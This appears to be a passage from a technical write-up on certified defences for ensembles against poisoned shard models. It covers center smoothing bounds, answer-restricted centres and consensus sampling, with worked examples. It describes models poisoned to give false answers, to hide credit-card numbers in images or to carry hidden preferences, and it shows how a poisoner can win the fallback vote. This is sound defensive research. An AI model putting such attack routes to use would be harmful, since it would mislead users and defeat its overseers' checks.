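*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) uses distance to limit how far a few changed outputs can move the result. The method protects a model against an attacker who slightly alters its input, for example by adding a little noise to an image. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. It works for any type of output for which a distance can be defined.

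Kumar and Goldstein tested this on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. In face detection, the output is a box around the face, and in one setting the certificate for a typical test image guaranteed that the box would still overlap the original by at least 80% under attack. The guarantee holds with 99% probability rather than with certainty because it relies on a random sample of disturbed copies.

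A partition ensemble can use the same idea, with the N shard answers in place of the outputs for disturbed copies. Because it has all N votes, the argument needs no sampling and the result is certain. A majority ball is a ball that contains more than N/2 of the answers. The ensemble finds the smallest majority ball and returns its centre, c.

1. Choose a radius r and let m be the number of answers within r of c.
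2. A poisoner changes k answers. At least m − k answers are still within r of c. If m − k is greater than N/2, the ball of radius r around c is still a majority ball.
3. Let c′ be the centre of the smallest majority ball after the attack, and r′ its radius. Since a majority ball of radius r exists, r′ is at most r.
4. Both balls contain more than half of the same N answers, so they have at least one answer in common. Call it y.
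5. By the triangle inequality, the distance from c to c′ is at most the distance from c to y plus the distance from y to c′, which is at most r + r′ and therefore at most 2r.

The centre therefore moves by at most 2r. As with the margin rule, this is also true if the collected answers are already poisoned. The poisoner's texts can be anything, and y may be one of them.

For example, suppose eleven answers lie at angles of 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 12, 14, 15, 30, 60 and 62 degrees from the centre. The smallest majority ball holds six answers and has a radius of 12 degrees. To withstand k changes, the defender needs a ball around the same centre that holds 6 + k answers.

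| Changed answers, k | Answers the ball must hold, m | Radius r | The centre moves at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14° | 28° |
| 2 | 8 | 15° | 30° |
| 3 | 9 | 30° | 60° |
| 4 | 10 | 60° | 120° |
| 5 | 11 | 62° | 124° |

The guarantee weakens gradually until the ball has to include answers that disagree, and then it weakens sharply. For 500 shard models and 50 changed answers, r is the distance from the centre to the 301st nearest answer.

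This rule resists the bridge text that joined Paris and Lyon when the program grouped answers by embedding. With seven identical Paris embeddings and four Lyon embeddings 60 degrees away, the smallest majority ball has a radius of zero. If the poisoner turns one Paris answer into a bridge, the remaining six are still a majority, so the centre does not move. When r is zero, the rule amounts to requiring more than N/2 + k identical votes. With a larger r, the answers may differ, and the guarantee loosens in proportion to r.

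A drawback is that the rule needs a majority, and distances decide which answers form it. Suppose five models answer Paris, three Lyon and three Marseille, with embeddings at 0, 60 and 80 degrees in a plane. The smallest ball around six answers has its centre at 70 degrees, between Lyon and Marseille, and a radius of 10 degrees. A ball that includes the five Paris answers and one other needs a radius of at least 30 degrees. The ensemble therefore returns a point that matches neither Lyon nor Marseille exactly, although Paris has the most votes and there is no attack. The certificate also gives a sign of the problem, because the seventh-closest answer is 70 degrees from the centre and the bound for one changed vote is 140 degrees.

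### When the centre has to be one of the answers

The centre of a ball is a vector, and usually no text has exactly that embedding. Since the user needs a text, the system could return the answer nearest to the centre. After an attack, some answers lie within r of the new centre, so the one nearest to it is within 3r of the old centre.

Another option is to consider only the answers as centres. Kumar and Goldstein do this because finding the smallest majority ball exactly is computationally infeasible for some distances. They choose the answer with the smallest median distance to all the answers, which requires only pairwise distances.

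The bound becomes 3r, where r is now the radius around the chosen answer. If the poisoner leaves that answer unchanged, its ball is still a majority ball of radius r, and the earlier proof still gives 2r. If the poisoner changes it, any other answer left in the ball is still within 2r of the rest, because two points in a ball are at most one diameter apart. The new winner therefore has a majority ball with a radius of at most 2r. That ball and the old one share an answer, so the winners are at most r + 2r = 3r apart.

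Restricting the choice to one of the answers can weaken the bound more than the change from 2r to 3r suggests, because r usually grows too. In the earlier example of scattered honest answers, each lies 35 degrees from a common centre and about 48 degrees from the others. The bound is therefore 70 degrees with a free centre but 144 degrees with an answer as the centre, which rules out very little.

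A planted text at the common centre wins this vote because its median distance to the others is about 35 degrees, compared with about 48 for an honest answer. It is also only 35 degrees from the previous winner, so the certificate holds even though the user receives the poisoner's text. The bound limits how far the returned embedding can move, but a poisoned answer can still win within that limit.

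The bounds also depend on the distance used. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, violates the triangle inequality. Kumar and Goldstein show that it obeys a weaker version with the right-hand side doubled, so 2r becomes 4r. Applying this version twice turns 3r into 10r. With r = 0.2, the bound for a restricted centre is then 2, the largest possible cosine distance, so it guarantees nothing. The angle contains the same information as the cosine but obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. A cosine distance of 0.2 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which gives a bound of 111 degrees out of a possible 180, so a defender should measure angles.

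### What closeness does not guarantee

All these bounds limit where an embedding can go, but the proof doesn't connect an embedding's position to the meaning of the text. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, a correct answer and a copy with its key fact changed were about 25 degrees apart on average. The guarantee for a single changed vote in the table above is 28 degrees, which is wide enough for the answer to change from true to false.

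Excluding such changes would require r to be well below 12 degrees, but r can never be smaller than the median distance of the answers from the centre. The free-text rationales that Xu, Ounis and colleagues measured had a median distance of about 30 degrees, so the bound there would be at least 60 degrees. The answers of at most six words that they measured had a median of about one degree, which could give a useful bound if the poisoner's budget is small.

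Xu, Ounis and colleagues note that distributed machine learning uses similar rules to resist corrupted updates, such as taking the median of the updates or choosing the one closest to its neighbours. A small error in an update usually does limited damage, and later updates can correct it. In a text answer, changing "safe" to "unsafe" may move the embedding only slightly, but the user acts on the opposite advice.

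Xu, Ounis and colleagues also consider approximate agreement, in which honest participants must settle on values that are close together and lie within the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They call this guarantee nearly empty for their data because honest proposals are so scattered that attacks fall inside the hull. Their distances do not quite show this, since the hull of eight honest embeddings has at most seven dimensions and embedding spaces usually have hundreds, so an attack would rarely lie exactly inside it. The scatter is still enough to defeat a rule based on distance from the centre.

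### Models that score each other's answers

A language model can calculate its probability of writing any given text, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. A vote can use these probabilities instead of an equivalence test or an embedding. A model that usually answers "It's Paris" will still give "Paris" a fair probability, so the two wordings support each other without any program deciding that they mean the same thing.

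Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from a version of the median. For every possible text, take the median of the probabilities that the models give it, and choose texts in proportion to these medians. A minority of bad models cannot push the median of a text far above what the good ones give it. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this distribution, so Kalai and colleagues propose an algorithm they call consensus sampling. It takes N models, a number s that the defender believes to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. In each round:

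1. The program picks a model at random, and the model writes a complete draft.
2. All N models calculate the probability of that draft.
3. The program accepts the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all N.

If the program has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. In a partition ensemble with at most k poisoned shards, s would be N − k.

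A small example has three models, one of them poisoned, with s = 2.

| Draft | Honest model A | Honest model B | Poisoned model | Chance of acceptance once drafted | Chance of being returned in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| "It's Paris" | 39% | 59% | 0% | 60% | 19.5% |
| "Lyon" | 1% | 1% | 100% | 3% | 1% |

Picking a model at random would return Lyon 34% of the time. Consensus sampling with five rounds returns Lyon 2.3% of the time, returns one of the Paris answers 90% of the time, and abstains 7.5% of the time.

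The guarantee applies to any set of unwanted texts, and nobody needs to list them in advance. The chance that the algorithm returns one of them is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. In the example, the limit for Lyon is 5 × 1% = 5%. The guarantee is close to what Ghitu and Wicker call validity. It doesn't ensure that the output stays the same.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the output has exactly the same distribution as if the safe models wrote all R drafts and the other models affected only which draft, if any, the program returns. This explains the guarantee, because a poisoned model can influence the choice among honest drafts but cannot insert its own text. The answer that gives Paris and then redirects official post to Lyon has almost no chance of reaching the user, because honest models almost never write that address. Capturing the representative,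 which defeats most of the clustering designs, does not work here.

Consensus sampling doesn't make the ensemble more accurate. If every honest model answers Paris 60% of the time and Lyon 40% of the time, a majority vote among many of them almost always returns Paris. Consensus sampling without poisoned models returns Lyon 40% of the time, the same as any single model. This matters a great deal for a partition ensemble, whose individual shard models are weak. In Levine and Feizi's experiment with handwritten digits, voting nearly doubled the accuracy of the average shard model. Consensus sampling limits rare harms, such as a false address that honest models would produce once in a million answers. It is a poor defence against mistakes that honest models often make, since R times the rate of a common error can exceed 100%.

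### When the models have too little in common

The guarantee against unwanted texts holds for any s, but the algorithm returns something useful only if the honest models give substantial probability to the same texts. Kalai and colleagues measure this by overlap. For two models, overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the lower of the two probabilities. In the example, honest models A and B overlap by 80%. If a majority of the models are safe, the overlap among them gives an upper limit on how often the algorithm abstains. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the limit after R rounds is 0.9ᴿ. It is 35% after ten rounds and falls below 1% after 44, but with 44 rounds the poisoner can also multiply the risk by up to 44.

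Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, and even harmless language models may have very little. They expect more overlap in restricted formats, such as yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. Exact matching also works well in these formats, but with consensus sampling the defender doesn't need to know the possible answers.

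The main test of consensus sampling used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, to represent two safe sources and one that secretly encoded a credit-card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. More importantly, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and shard models trained on different data would overlap much less.

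Consensus sampling did worse in a test on fine-tuned language models by Narang and colleagues. Set to assume that only one model was safe (s = 1), it returned nothing for 64 requests. With s = 1, whether a response is returned depends on the lowest probability any model gives it, and a model trained to begin with "Eagle:" gives almost no probability to a response that begins with "Topaz:". When some of the training data taught bad medical advice, the algorithm returned almost no medical answers. In a third setting, the models had picked up a hidden preference for pandas or eagles from sequences of numbers. There the algorithm rarely abstained, but it let through more of that preference than a rule that combined the models token by token.

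*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) simulated unsafe models by distorting the probabilities of safe ones, and measured how often consensus sampling abstained. It abstained in 72% of runs when safe models were the majority, and in 83% when the unsafe ones colluded. The paper also proposes a version that always answers. After R failed rounds, it keeps up to s of the rejected drafts, favouring those that came closest to acceptance, and returns the draft whose N − s highest probabilities have the largest sum. The final response came from a safe model in 83% of runs, and in 68% under collusion, compared with 20% and 1% for the original algorithm when abstentions are counted as failures.

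The proof for this version adds a term to the earlier bound for runs that reach the fallback, and treats that term as negligible. But the chance of reaching the fallback is the same as the original algorithm's chance of abstaining, which was 72% in the paper's tests, so most responses came from a step that the proof does not cover.

The fallback may even help a poisoner. With 500 shard models, 50 of them poisoned, and ten rounds, s is 450, so the program keeps all ten rejected drafts. It then adds up the 50 highest probabilities for each draft. If every poisoned model gives the same malicious text a probability of 100%, that text gets the maximum total of 50, and an honest draft can tie with it only if at least 50 models also give that draft 100%. One model in ten is poisoned, so at least one of the ten drafts would be the malicious text at least about 65% of the time.
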